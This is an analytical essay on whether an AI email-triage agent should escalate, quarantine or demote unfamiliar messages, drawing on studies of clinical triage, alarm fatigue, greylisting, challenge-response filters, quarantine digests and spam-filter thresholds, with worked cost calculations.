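The models also erred in different directions. When asked whether each patient needed admission, Alibaba's Qwen 3 identified about 79% of those whom the physicians admitted but correctly cleared only 57% of the others. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% and correctly cleared about 85%. Both models assessed the same patients with the same prompt, which did not mention the relative harm of the two errors. Nobody had chosen either model's tendency as a policy. A user who wants an agent to escalate when in doubt should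 therefore tell it to and check that it does, because it may not do so by default.

Tests from the summer of 2026 show better results on textbook emergencies. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 short cases, half of them emergencies, and tested six models on each case three times. The models sent between 93% and 100% of the emergencies to hospital. Results were worse in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which used 150 questions about breathing problems. On the 50 questions requiring immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

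Cai and colleagues also cite a much less favourable result from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who ran 960 structured tests on ChatGPT Health. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but undertriaged 51.6% of all emergencies. When a friend or relative in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases changed, mostly towards less urgent care. Cai and colleagues suggest that models do well when an emergency has its usual features and struggle when the urgency depends on incomplete information or on how an illness develops. If so, their errors are concentrated among the items this policy is for. I would put more weight on this pattern than on any of the averages, though it rests on invented cases.

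### Deciding half and passing on the rest

A triage system need not decide every case. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) evaluated 16 decision models, which assign a probability to each of a fixed set of categories instead of writing an answer. On full triage, the best model agreed with an existing algorithm on only 56.1% of 10,000 real cases. The models did better at spotting emergencies early from a patient's main complaint, risk factors and answers to a few warning-sign questions. Given one emergency and one non-emergency at random, the best model would rank the emergency higher about 87% of the time.

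With an error margin of 5%, that model could determine whether the case was an emergency for about half of users. The other half would presumably answer more questions before anyone escalated their cases, since Bontrup recommends using the models to shorten symptom assessments, not to replace the triage software behind them. An inbox agent can also gather more information by looking up a case number, but it has no standard list of remaining questions to ask.

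The 5% margin is also generous. The formula for the escalation threshold gives this margin when a miss is 20 times as bad as a question. A stricter margin leaves fewer cases for the system to decide. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) shows this with results for a clinical system called Decision2Care. With a minimum confidence of 0.70, the system decided 49.3% of cases and was right on 98.5% of those. Raising the minimum to 0.80 increased accuracy to 99.3% but cut the share it decided to 27.1%, which would leave nearly three in four cases for someone to review.

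### When attention runs out

The main objection to escalation is that a person can examine only so many items. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that sends every patient to the emergency department. On their test, the rule would catch all 25 emergencies but also send in all 25 people who did not need to go.

Penalizing each escalation does not solve this if the penalty is too low. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* also let its system refer cases to a clinician, treated referral as harmless, and varied the penalty for it. The system's calculated loss fell from 1.08 to between 0.28 and 0.40, but at the lowest penalty it referred every case. The calculation did not limit how many cases the clinicians could take.

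The estimates in the previous section have the same weakness, since each escalation counts as one minute whether it is the first of the day or the hundredth. The hundredth should count for more, because by then the owner is tired, late for something else, or no longer reading properly.

Hospitals call this problem alarm fatigue. Staff who hear many alarms that need no action respond more slowly or stop responding. In a study published in 2014, Drew and colleagues counted every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. They recorded more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the about 12,700 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that they examined, 89% were false. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 incidents involving alarms between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in a death.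 Fatigue was not the only cause, but in some cases staff had turned the alarm off.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centers, the teams that monitor organizations' networks, and interviewed 21. The title reflects how analysts see their workload. Many of the alarms they called false were what the paper calls benign triggers, in which the software had correctly detected something unusual but the organization had an innocent explanation, such as an employee working from an airport.

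Benign triggers are the closest match in this literature to the owner's unfamiliar messages, and they provide evidence both for and against escalation. The analysts needed to know their organization well to explain an alarm, and they often carried this knowledge in their heads, which supports asking a person with context. But most of what they investigated was merely unusual, so a policy of escalating everything new will escalate many such items wherever new items are common.

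Ten messages a day are far fewer than 187 alarms per bed, so the hospital evidence shouldn't be decisive against light use of escalation. Escalation should be judged by how many messages it produces and what they displace. False alarms may also affect how much she trusts the agent, which is a separate problem.

### Ten unfamiliar messages, then a hundred

The owner has half an hour a day to read messages, enough for twenty. Suppose that ten unfamiliar messages arrive each day, that 5% of them matter, and that missing an important one loses her 100 minutes. If the agent escalates all ten, they take 15 minutes to read and include one important message every two days. She therefore reads for about 30 minutes to avoid each 100-minute loss, so escalating them is worthwhile.

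Escalating the ten messages is still worthwhile after counting what they displace. Her half hour was already full, so ten familiar messages have to drop off the list. If each of those had a 2% chance of mattering just as much, she loses 0.2 important messages a day on average and gains 0.5. If each had a 6% chance, she would lose more than she gained. When the reader has no spare time, an agent should escalate an unfamiliar message only if its expected value is higher than that of the message it displaces.

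Now suppose she starts selling abroad, and a hundred of the 200 messages are unfamiliar. Reading the unfamiliar ones would take two and a half hours. If the agent escalates all of them and she stops after the first twenty, she sees about a fifth of the important unfamiliar messages. She would also miss all the familiar mail, including customer questions that the agent could have ranked well.

Her best response depends on how many of the hundred messages matter. If it is still 5%, five a day are important, and reading all hundred would take 150 minutes and save her 500. The agent is then right to escalate them, and she should find more time or pay someone to help. If the extra ninety are all junk in formats that the agent hasn't seen, only one message in 200 matters. Reading the hundred then takes 150 minutes and saves 50, so escalating them all would be a mistake even if she had the time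 to read them.

Senders can push her into this second position. If odd-looking messages go straight to the top of the list, marketers and fraudsters have a reason to make their messages look odd. Patients in an emergency department rarely compete this way, which is another reason the medical precedent favors escalation more than an inbox would.

### A cap, and a ranking within it

Defenders of escalation reply that it can be limited. The agent could escalate at most ten unfamiliar messages a day, choosing those that seem most likely to matter. The table shows the results for a hundred unfamiliar messages, five of them important, assuming each takes a minute and a half to review.

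| What the agent and the owner do | Reading time | Important messages she sees, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates all 100; she reads them all | 150 minutes | 5 |
| Agent escalates all 100; she reads the first 20 | 30 minutes | 1 |
| Agent escalates 10 at random | 15 minutes | 0.5 |
| Agent escalates the 10 it ranks highest | 15 minutes | 2.8 |
| Agent escalates the 20 it ranks highest | 30 minutes | 3.7 |

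The last two rows are based on the assumptions that the agent ranks messages as well as Bontrup's best model ranked emergencies, and that the scores of important and unimportant messages follow bell curves of equal width. With a ranking that good and a cap of ten, a reader finds nearly three times as many important messages as by reading the first twenty to arrive, in half the time.

The ranking is the weak point, because Bontrup's model had answers to questions that doctors designed to reveal emergencies, whereas the agent has only a stranger's email. The true result for a cap of ten is therefore probably between 0.5 and 2.8. Ranking by confidence can also miss errors, even on ordinary cases. Decision2Care did well, since the half of cases it would have handed over contained 67 of its 71 errors. But two of the three versions of a rival system in the same comparison got some of their most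 confident answers wrong, so no cut-off, however strict, left a set of cases free of errors.

The agent can do better by ranking items by what would happen if they were real, which is often easier to judge from a message than how likely they are to be real. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes a tool that works partly this way. It estimates three risks for each arriving patient: needing critical care or dying in hospital, needing emergency surgery, and being admitted. If either of the first two risks passes its threshold, the tool recommends one of the top two triage levels. The risk of an ordinary admission only affects which of the lower three levels it recommends. The nurse sees the recommendation and the reasons for it, then makes the decision.

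An inbox agent could similarly use Gardiner's condition to rank messages rather than exclude them. It would put messages that describe a realistic way serious harm could occur at the top and the rest below. Fraudsters often write about deadlines and payments, so the agent would need to check the sender before putting a message at the top.

Important messages do not arrive evenly, so a strict cap of ten a day would exclude the eleventh on a day when the tax office, the court and the bank all write. A weekly allowance would handle this better, and so would an exemption for anything that cannot wait until the next day. The agent should also leave places empty on quiet days. It should tell the owner how many unfamiliar messages did not fit, because an owner who always sees exactly ten cannot tell whether the agent left out two others or ninety. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* reports referral rates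 alongside losses for the same reason. The agent does not escalate messages over the cap, so a capped policy always needs a second policy for handling them.

### Sending the item to someone else

The last reply is that the agent can escalate an item to someone other than the user. In the Thessaloniki hospital, a physician who was unsure of a patient's level consulted a senior emergency physician. The owner could let her agent send the hosting alert to the contractor who built her website, and a puzzling tax notice to her accountant. Each would probably judge the item better than she could, so asking them is more useful, and neither item would take up one of her twenty places.

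This works only if the agent recognises enough about the item to know who would understand it, which is easier than knowing whether it matters. An agent can tell that an alert concerns a website, for example, without knowing whether the site is in danger. The approach fails for the note about the uncle's house, because only the owner has the relevant context. It also raises a privacy concern, since she may not want an agent to forward a court letter to anybody without asking her.

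Other people's attention is also limited. Alamoudi and colleagues report that the monthly number of online consultation requests in England roughly tripled in two years, to 8.3 million by October 2025. A practice that forwards every doubtful request to its most experienced doctor will soon leave her with a backlog. The contractor may also be glad to look at one alert a month, but will start ignoring them or charging for them if they arrive daily.

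A second AI model can review unfamiliar items much more cheaply. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on conversations in which a patient might need an emergency referral. Jev made 925 decisions in under two minutes, at an estimated cost of about two cents per thousand. It agreed with two larger language models on 76% and 81% of decisions, and even the most similar pair of models agreed on only 81.5%. An agent could therefore ask a second model about every unfamiliar message and prioritize those on which the two disagree. Agreement would be less informative, because two models trained on a lot of legal text but given no information about the owner's family can easily make the same mistake and judge the note about her uncle's house unimportant.

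## The case for holding unfamiliar items in quarantine

If an agent can escalate only a limited number of messages, quarantine is the obvious place for unfamiliar ones over the limit. Defenders of quarantine would also put most of the unfamiliar messages within the limit there.

They argue first that holding an item commits no one to much. If the note about the uncle's house is about furniture, the owner has lost a few seconds, and if it is about an inheritance, she can usually still answer it. She also reads the held messages together, at a time she chooses, which is why the earlier example allowed 0.2 minutes for each instead of a full minute.

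Holding an item also gives the agent time to learn more about it. The stranger may write again, a blacklist may add the fraudster's address, or a second alert may confirm that the website is in trouble. Suppose that 60% of people with important business write again within two days, and 5% of everyone else does. If a message has a 1% chance of being important, a second message in that time raises the chance to about 11%, which is above the 8% at which the agent should escalate. If no second message comes, the chance falls to about 0.4%.

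Those figures are invented, and the real ones could be much less helpful. Marketing software sends follow-ups automatically, while a court may write only once. If unimportant senders follow up as often as important ones, a second message is not evidence that the item is important.

Email administrators have used holds against spam for more than twenty years, so there is some evidence on how well they work.

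### Greylisting

A server that uses greylisting temporarily refuses mail from unfamiliar senders. Proper mail software tries again later, but much spam software moves on to the next address on its list.

*Email Greylisting* (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012) sets out the standard procedure. The receiving server records the sending machine's IP address (its numerical address), the return address and the first recipient, and replies with a temporary error. If the sender retries between one minute and 24 hours later, the server accepts the message and stops delaying mail from that IP address. A retry after 24 hours counts as a first attempt. The server also deletes its record of any IP address that has sent nothing for a set period, by default at least a week.

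The message waits in the sender's outgoing queue, not on the receiving server. If every retry fails, the sending software gives up after a few days and returns the message to the sender. The mailbox owner doesn't learn of the failure, but the sender does, and can telephone or send a letter. When a message expires in a quarantine folder, normally nobody gets this warning.

Waiting does separate senders that retry from those that don't. In *Greylisting Still Works*, Levine examined a year of logs from his own server and found that roughly two thirds of about 432,000 sending machines never retried. In a follow-up on CircleID, he tested a second theory, that blacklists would list spammers while their mail waited. Of 10,616 IP addresses his server greylisted in one week in 2011, only 5.3% were on a blacklist when they came back, and he thought even that figure was probably too high. The few that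 were blacklisted later were added hours or days afterwards.

So almost all of the benefit came from how the senders behaved. A reader objected that Levine had not reported how long the senders waited, and that five minutes would leave little time for a blacklist to be updated. The objection is fair, and it suggests a hold of a day or two might gain more from other people's discoveries than greylisting does, though Levine's logs don't show how much more.

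Greylisting often delays mail for longer than the configured wait. In *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*, Pagani, De Astis and colleagues examined four months of records from a university department's mail server in Milan. The server refused mail from unknown senders for five minutes, but only half of the greylisted messages arrived within ten minutes, and some took more than 50. The records did not distinguish wanted mail from spam, so the researchers also sent test messages from ten webmail providers to a server that refused them for six hours. Hotmail tried 94 times and Gmail nine, while AOL gave up after about half an hour.

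Greylisting is still in use. *Greylisting*, a page in the current documentation for the mail server Stalwart, recommends it because it uses few resources, since the server does not have to analyse the message. For a triage agent, this is also its main limitation. A retry is evidence that the sender runs proper mail software, but the furniture dealer and the court probably both do, so a retry would not help the agent judge which message is important.

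Spammers can also learn to pass the test. In experiments with malware that sent most of the world's spam in 2014, Pagani and colleagues found that greylisting blocked two families completely, but a third, Kelihos, waited at least five minutes, the default delay in popular greylisting software, and tried again. Kucherawy and Crocker point out that a legitimate sender who writes rarely may drop out of the server's records and have to wait each time. A court that writes to the owner twice in ten years would be such a sender.

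### Challenge-response filtering

A challenge-response filter holds any message from an unknown address and emails the sender a challenge, such as a request to reply or to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs). If the sender responds, the filter delivers the message and adds the address to a list of approved senders. Otherwise, the message eventually expires.

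Isacenkova and Balzarotti (2011), in *Measurement and Evaluation of a Real World Deployment*, studied a commercial filter of this kind that protected 19,426 accounts at 47 companies during the second half of 2010. The companies received about 90 million emails. The filter delivered mail from whitelisted senders at once and dropped mail from blacklisted ones. It checked messages from all other senders with a virus scanner and two other tests, then held those that passed for up to 30 days. Each user received a daily digest of held messages and could release or delete any of them.

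| Stage | Messages |
|---|---|
| From senders on neither list | 11,590,532 |
| Dropped by the other checks | 7,290,922 |
| Held, with a challenge to the sender | 4,299,610 |
| Released because the sender solved the challenge | 150,809 (3.5% of those held) |
| Released by the user from the digest | 55,850 (1.3% of those held) |

Users made more than a quarter of all releases themselves. In these cases the sender had never received the challenge or had not solved it, and the message would have expired if nobody had read the digest.

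Half of the released messages arrived within 30 minutes, and a sender who had not responded to a challenge within four hours probably never would. Messages released from the digest typically took between four hours and three days. Since 94% of the mail in users' inboxes came from whitelisted senders and arrived immediately, Isacenkova and Balzarotti estimate that only 0.6% of inbox mail was more than a day late. About one spam message got through for every 10,000 challenges.

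These are good results for quarantine, but they count only the messages users rescued, not the wanted messages they missed. The average account had about 221 messages held, and its user rescued about three. Isacenkova and Balzarotti had no access to the text of the messages, so nobody knows how many of the other four million the users would have wanted.

The filter also created work for other people. About half of the challenges never reached anyone, mostly because the address did not exist. Up to 45% may have gone to people who had sent nothing, since spammers often forge a real person's address. Some companies' servers were also blacklisted because their challenges were mistaken for spam, and four stayed on at least one blacklist for between 17 and 129 consecutive days.

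An essay on Science 2.0 lists further objections to filters that hold email until the sender answers a challenge. Order confirmations, bank statements and travel itineraries come from programs that do not answer challenges. Two people who both use such filters may each wait for the other to respond. Someone writing to do the recipient a favour may be annoyed by the challenge and give up.

The senders of all three of the owner's unfamiliar messages could fail this test. The alert about her website comes from a program, and the court may use an address that nobody reads, so the challenge may go unanswered in both cases. The stranger with news of her uncle's house may decide that writing once was enough. A fraudster who has targeted her is more likely to respond because he wants something from her, and he can now use a language model to answer a simple challenge.

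Brad Templeton wrote one of the first challenge/response spam filters in 1997. In *Proper principles for Challenge/Response anti-spam systems*, he blames much of the anger at these filters on bad design. He would challenge only mail that other filters cannot classify, and never automated mail or mailing lists. He also calls a regular digest of blocked messages vital, because some people will not answer a challenge and some software can't. So although he defends challenges, he still relies on the recipient to look through the held mail.

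### The quarantine folder and its digest

The simplest form of quarantine requires no action from the sender. The software puts the message in a folder, and the user may receive a periodic digest of the folder's contents. Microsoft's rules for business email are a good example because they specify who may release a message and when it is deleted.

Microsoft says the service keeps quarantined spam and phishing messages for 15 or 30 days by default, depending on the policy, and then deletes them permanently. Most administrators can set this period to anything from 1 to 30 days. Users can normally release their own spam, bulk mail and ordinary phishing messages. Microsoft says they can also preview a message with its links disabled, so looking at it is fairly safe. For malware and high-confidence phishing, users can at most ask an administrator to release the message.

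The digest shows each message's sender, subject and date, and an administrator can have it sent every four hours, daily or weekly. But according to Microsoft, the digest is off in two of the default policies, including one that gives users full power to release their messages. Without the digest, those users have to remember to check the quarantine folder for messages to release.

| Mechanism | Where the message waits | What releases it | What happens if nothing does |
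|---|---|---|---|
| Greylisting | The sender's outgoing queue | A retry, by default after 1 minute to 24 hours | The sending software gives up, usually after 2 to 7 days, and notifies the sender |
| Challenge-response | A holding area on the recipient's side | The sender's response, or the recipient's choice | In the filter Isacenkova and Balzarotti studied, deletion after 30 days |
| Folder with digest | A quarantine folder | The recipient or an administrator | In Microsoft's service, permanent deletion, by default after 15 or 30 days |

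The holding time has to allow for people being away. According to Petri, Microsoft extended the quarantine period for malware from 15 to 30 days after customers asked for more time to review it. An administrator replying to Graham_Hill_UWL (2023), *Why is it secure to keep messages longer in Quarantine?*, preferred 30 days because people where he works often take holidays of more than 15. Brandeis University's system deletes quarantined mail after seven days, according to its *Email Digest*, so someone who took two weeks off could lose messages without having had a chance to see them.

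### Whether anyone opens the folder

Surveys differ widely on how often people check their filtered mail. In a 2008 Virus Bulletin poll, reported in *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering*, 12% of respondents never checked for wrongly filtered mail and 26% did so only occasionally. DMA's *Investigating Email* reports that more than half of 2,051 British adults claimed in December 2019 to check their spam or junk folder every day. MediaPost's *Boxed Out Of The Inbox* describes a 2025 survey of 985 people in several countries, in which 14% never looked and another 25% looked only a few times a year.

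Virus Bulletin is a security publication, so its readers are probably more careful than most people. All three surveys also rely on what people say about their own habits. None measured the review rate, which counts only items that someone examines in time. If messages arrive at random times, a person who checks once a month will see fewer than half of those with a two-week deadline before it passes.

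Some organisations make it easy for users to skip the daily digest of their quarantined mail. The University of Connecticut's help page *Sending Daily Quarantine Message to Your Junk Folder* also tells users that they may ignore the digest. USC's *What is the User Digest?* explains how to turn the digest off or send it to a folder outside the inbox. Users presumably asked for these options because they didn't want a daily list of junk mail in their inbox.

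Someone who opens the quarantine folder may still leave a useful item there. In a study of how people handle suspicious email in virtual reality headsets, *Oh, sh*t! I actually opened the document!* (2024), 17 participants saw a message that the software had wrongly marked as spam, and they were content to leave it in the spam folder. The warning banner may have convinced them. An agent should expect the same result if it labels its folder "probably junk" instead of the more accurate "not yet sorted".

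Paul Graham, a programmer who did influential work on spam filters, argued that hiding even a small amount of wanted mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because users then have to search the spam folder for it. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* cites this argument but adds that a wrongly filtered message does much less harm if the filter moves it to a folder than if it deletes it. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on how often someone reviews the folder. One business owner told Pew Research Center that he received over 50 junk emails for every genuine inquiry. He was sure he had lost customers this way, "almost always from people I do not know", but could not find out how many.

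### The cost of an unopened folder

The earlier cost example assumed that the owner always reviews the folder. Suppose instead that she examines only a share r of the held items in time. A reviewed item costs 0.2 + 10p minutes on average, as before. An unreviewed one costs 100p, exactly as if the agent had demoted it. The expected cost of quarantine is then

r(0.2 + 10p) + (1 − r)100p.

Escalation still costs 1 minute, so quarantine is cheaper as long as p is below (1 − 0.2r)/(100 − 90r).

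| Review rate | Quarantine beats escalation when p is below | Expected cost of holding an item with p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 4.3% | 0.37 |
| 75% | 2.6% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.65 |
| 25% | 1.2% | 0.83 |
| 0% | 1% | 1.00 |

The first lapses in review do the most damage. If the owner skips one item in ten, the highest chance of importance at which the agent should hold an item falls from 8% to 4.3%. Holding an item with a 5% chance of being important loses her 0.7 minutes if she reviews everything, but 1.13 minutes if she skips one in ten, in which case the agent should have interrupted her instead.

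The lower limit stays at about 0.22% whatever the review rate. Quarantine beats demotion when p is above that limit, because an unreviewed item leads to the same loss under both policies and a reviewed one leads to a smaller loss under quarantine. A neglected quarantine folder is a poor substitute for escalation, but in this example it is never worse than demotion for an item above the limit.

Neglect also weakens the earlier result for an agent that knows only that p lies between 0.1% and 10%. Quarantine had the smallest maximum regret in that result, 0.2 minutes compared with 0.9 for escalation. If the owner reviews only half of what the agent holds, quarantine's maximum regret rises to 4.6 minutes. It stays below escalation's only if she reviews at least 92%. An agent that doesn't know her review rate, or knows that it is below 92%, has little reason to quarantine such items by default.

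### Why reviewers miss rare items

Even a diligent reviewer will overlook some important messages, and she will probably overlook a larger share when they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did.

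Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018) ran the closest test to an inbox, in which people handled 300 simulated work emails. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, and an attack was more likely to succeed when attacks were rarest. The participants were looking for harmful messages among ordinary ones, whereas the owner is looking for important messages among junk. Her task seems no easier, because an important message can look like almost anything.

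To add this effect to the earlier example, suppose the owner opens the folder every time but overlooks 30% of the important messages in it. The average loss from holding an item is then 0.2 + 37p. Quarantine has the lowest average loss only when p is between about 0.32% and 2.2%, instead of between 0.22% and 8%. Always opening the folder but reading it with ordinary human attention is therefore only a little better than reviewing half of it perfectly.

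Unfamiliar items should not share a folder with spam. Ten unfamiliar messages a day make 70 a week, and if 5% of them matter, an owner who checks the folder weekly will find three or four important ones each time. If the folder also collects 300 pieces of spam a week, fewer than one message in a hundred is important, and she has about five times as much to read and is more likely to miss the ones that matter.

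### Messages that cannot wait

The longer the owner goes between reviews, the more often urgent messages expire in the folder. If messages arrive at random and the owner reviews the folder every seven days, a message that needs an answer within two days will be seen too late about 71% of the time. With a daily review, it will always be seen in time. Microsoft's most frequent digest comes every four hours, so a bank's request to confirm a payment within the hour would still be seen too late three times in four.

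An agent that cannot judge importance can often still judge urgency. It can estimate how soon a message would need an answer if it were genuine, and set the holding time accordingly. The bank's request would go straight to the owner. The hosting alert might wait an hour or two while the agent checks the company's status page, and the note about the uncle's house could wait until Friday. The court letter should wait a day at most, because the owner may need most of the time before the deadline to find a lawyer. A short hold is safer than a long one when the agent can't tell how urgent a message is, for example because the details are in an attachment it can't open.

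Kucherawy and Crocker similarly warn administrators to weigh the consequences of greylisting where mail must arrive promptly, especially for financial, transactional or security-related messages. As with escalation, the agent should check the sender before it shortens a hold, because fraudsters invent deadlines.

### Expiry that escalates

Most email systems delete what nobody has reviewed. This is sensible for junk, but an item whose importance nobody has judged is then permanently lost just because nobody looked at it. The agent could instead show the item to the owner when its holding time runs out.

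The benefit depends heavily on how long the agent waits. Suppose the owner reviews half of the folder after two days and the agent then escalates the other half. The expected loss is 0.6 + 10p minutes, because each escalated item takes a full minute and has also been delayed. This is lower than the loss from immediate escalation up to p = 4%, compared with 1.6% if the unreviewed half expires. Below about p = 1.1%, letting the unreviewed half expire gives the lower expected loss.

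If the loss grew by five minutes a day and the agent waited a week before escalating, almost none of this advantage would remain. Holding the item and escalating when the hold expires would be the best choice only for p between about 1.5% and 1.8%. A 30-day hold followed by an alert would be useless for most purposes.

The owner may also stop opening the folder once she knows the agent will eventually show her everything. Every held item would then become a late escalation, with a loss of 1 + 10p, which is worse than escalating it on arrival. A partial solution is to escalate at expiry only the items that meet Gardiner's condition of a credible threat, and to drop the rest after a final mention in the digest.

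Shorter digests would help keep the review rate up. Templeton would sort the list so that the messages least like spam come first, and would show a few lines of each. HBS Cloud Services documents a product that can leave out messages that are almost certainly spam, which saves time and raises the share of important messages among the rest. But this works only if the score is reliable, and the court letter that scored 0.9 for "ignore" would be among the first messages left out. For unfamiliar items, the agent should use the score to order the digest but keep every item in it.

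A language model can also write a more informative entry than a sender, subject and date. An entry such as "Possible court deadline, sender not verified" gives the owner a reason to open a message she might otherwise pass over in her twelve seconds. If the digest still grows too long for her to finish, the agent can see which entries she never reaches and should stop counting them as quarantined.

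## The case for demoting unfamiliar items by default

Some people would see little wrong with a quarantine folder that nobody opens, and would have the agent simply file unfamiliar messages away.

They would argue that anyone can write to her, and very few strangers who do have anything she needs. Reading their messages takes time away from customers, whose messages the agent can rank well. A stranger with serious business will write again, telephone or send a letter, so she loses a few days at most. And if every new kind of message reached her, the people who could most easily produce new kinds would soon fill her half hour.

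Demotion also takes no more of her time if unfamiliar messages grow from ten a day to a thousand, whereas an agent that escalates or quarantines them would have to ration her attention.

The argument depends most on the premise that serious senders try again, which is mostly an assumption. The other premises are better supported. Researchers have measured how much mail is junk, the economics of sending it in bulk are well understood, and her time is plainly limited.

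### How much unsolicited mail is junk

The share of spam in research datasets ranges from 16.6% to 88.2%, according to Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering*. The share also changes quickly. Fawcett combined his own saved mail with one man's spam from 2002 and estimated that the weekly share of spam would have moved between about 67% and 99%. Most mail is therefore junk in many inboxes at most times, but an agent relying on a rate it learned a few months ago may be badly wrong.

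These figures describe mail before spam filtering, but a triage agent usually works on what is left afterward. In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) studied such filtered mail from his own Italian and English inbox. He labelled 231 emails, marking 119 as noise and 68 as needing a reply or a task, but he sampled them by predicted type, so the proportions in the whole inbox may differ. He later checked 118 emails that at least one of two AI models had classified as a commercial offer or spam. Only three were offers and seven were spam, because Gmail had already filtered out most such mail.

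Neither study separates strangers from known senders, but Wiggins's test offers limited evidence about messages an agent can't place. His sorter skipped 21 of the 90 test emails, and he had labelled five of those (24%) "priority", compared with six of the 69 it sorted (9%). The counts are tiny, and he had added older priority messages to balance his data, which inflates both rates. Still, demoting every email the sorter was unsure about would have hidden five of his eleven priority messages.

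The claim about bulk novelty has better support. *Enforcing Bulk Mail Classification* points out that a marketer can send billions of emails at negligible cost and needs only a handful of sales to make a profit. Fawcett recounts that in April 2003 spammers flooded inboxes with offers of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", and the campaign's telltale words soon lost most of their value to a filter. Spammers also put stray punctuation and hidden text inside ordinary words to make old junk look new. A company that runs millions of mailboxes can notice when thousands of people receive the same odd message, but an agent that sees one inbox can't. Language models also now let a spammer write a different message to each person.

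In *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 16,000 AI agents looking for partners by message amid heavy spam. When agents read messages in order of arrival, they missed every genuine request. When they read messages with a refundable deposit first, each request drew about 60% of the partners it needed. This supports the claim that attention is the scarce resource, but the successful rule gave strangers a way to show they were serious rather than demoting them. A court is unlikely to pay a deposit to reach our business owner, so she couldn't rely on that rule alone.

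### Whether serious senders try again

In the earlier example, the owner always loses 100 minutes when the agent demotes an important message. Suppose instead that some important senders reach her another way, and that she then loses only 10 minutes, the same as from a delay. She still loses 1 minute to escalation and an average of 0.2 + 10p minutes to quarantine, where p is the chance that the message is important.

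| Important senders who reach her another way | Average loss from demoting an important message | Demotion is the cheapest policy when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 minutes | 0.22% |
| 50% | 55 minutes | 0.44% |
| 80% | 28 minutes | 1.1% |
| 95% | 14.5 minutes | 4.4% |

If one unfamiliar message in 20 matters, demotion is the best policy only when more than 95% of important senders would get through by another route. If one in 200 matters, about 56% is enough. People who disagree about demotion may be disagreeing about how often unfamiliar messages matter and how many important senders would get through by another route.

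The greylisting studies don't settle this, because they measured retries by mail software that had received an error message. A sender whose message the agent demotes hears nothing, and may assume that the recipient is slow to reply or has refused. Whether he tries again then depends on how much he wants something from her, which is a poor guide to how much she needs to hear from him. A salesman will follow up for weeks, while a neighbour who wrote to say that water was coming through her uncle's roof may feel he has done enough.

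Some senders have another way to reach the owner and a reason to use it. Many courts also send papers by post, and a bank that suspects fraud may telephone. The owner can help by putting a phone number on her website with a note that software screens her email, though people who never visit the site won't see it.

### Spam filters at three cost ratios

Spam filtering has the longest record of automatic demotion, and researchers asked early on how cautious a filter should be. Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, tested filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a mailing list for linguists. They assumed that blocking a legitimate message was λ times as bad as letting a spam message through. A filter should then block a message only if its probability of being spam is above

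λ / (1 + λ).

(This differs slightly from the escalation threshold, because here it costs nothing to show the user a message she wanted.)

They chose λ according to what happened to a blocked message. If the filter only flagged it and left it in the mailbox, the two mistakes were about equally bad, so λ was 1. If the filter returned it with an apology and asked the sender to write to a private address, λ was 9, to account for the extra work. If the filter deleted it, λ was 999, which matches the threshold Sahami and colleagues used at Microsoft in 1998.

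The best filter in all three cases was naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from individual words as if they were independent. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Androutsopoulos and colleagues report. The last column divides the cost with no filter by the cost with this one, so a value above 1 means the filter is an improvement.

| What happens to a blocked message | λ | Threshold | Spam blocked, out of 481 | Legitimate mail blocked, out of 2,412 | Cost without filter ÷ cost with it |
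|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter flags it | 1 | 0.5 | 396 | 4 | 5.41 |
| The filter returns it to the sender | 9 | 0.9 | 373 | 2 | 3.82 |
| The filter deletes it | 999 | 0.999 | 306 | 0 | 2.86 |

The result for deletion is very fragile. One wrongly deleted message would have cut the score from 2.86 to about 0.4, which is worse than using no filter. Naive Bayes beat no filter at only one of the 14 settings tried, and nobody could have known in advance which one. Another method wrongly blocked about four messages and scored 0.12, roughly eight times as bad as no filter. A companion paper, *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, concluded that Naive Bayes was "not viable when blocked messages are deleted" but useful with a safety net.

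A wrong demotion does more harm when it is harder to recover from. The business owner's agent could flag a message if the chance that it matters is below 50%, return it if the chance is below 10%, and delete it only if the chance is below 0.1%. If an unfamiliar message had a 5% chance of mattering, flagging or returning it would be acceptable, but deleting it would be reckless.

The threshold for archiving a message should be much closer to the one for deleting it, even though a copy survives, because our owner reads only the agent's list. Androutsopoulos and colleagues set λ at 1 for flagging, but their user still saw the flagged messages in her mailbox.

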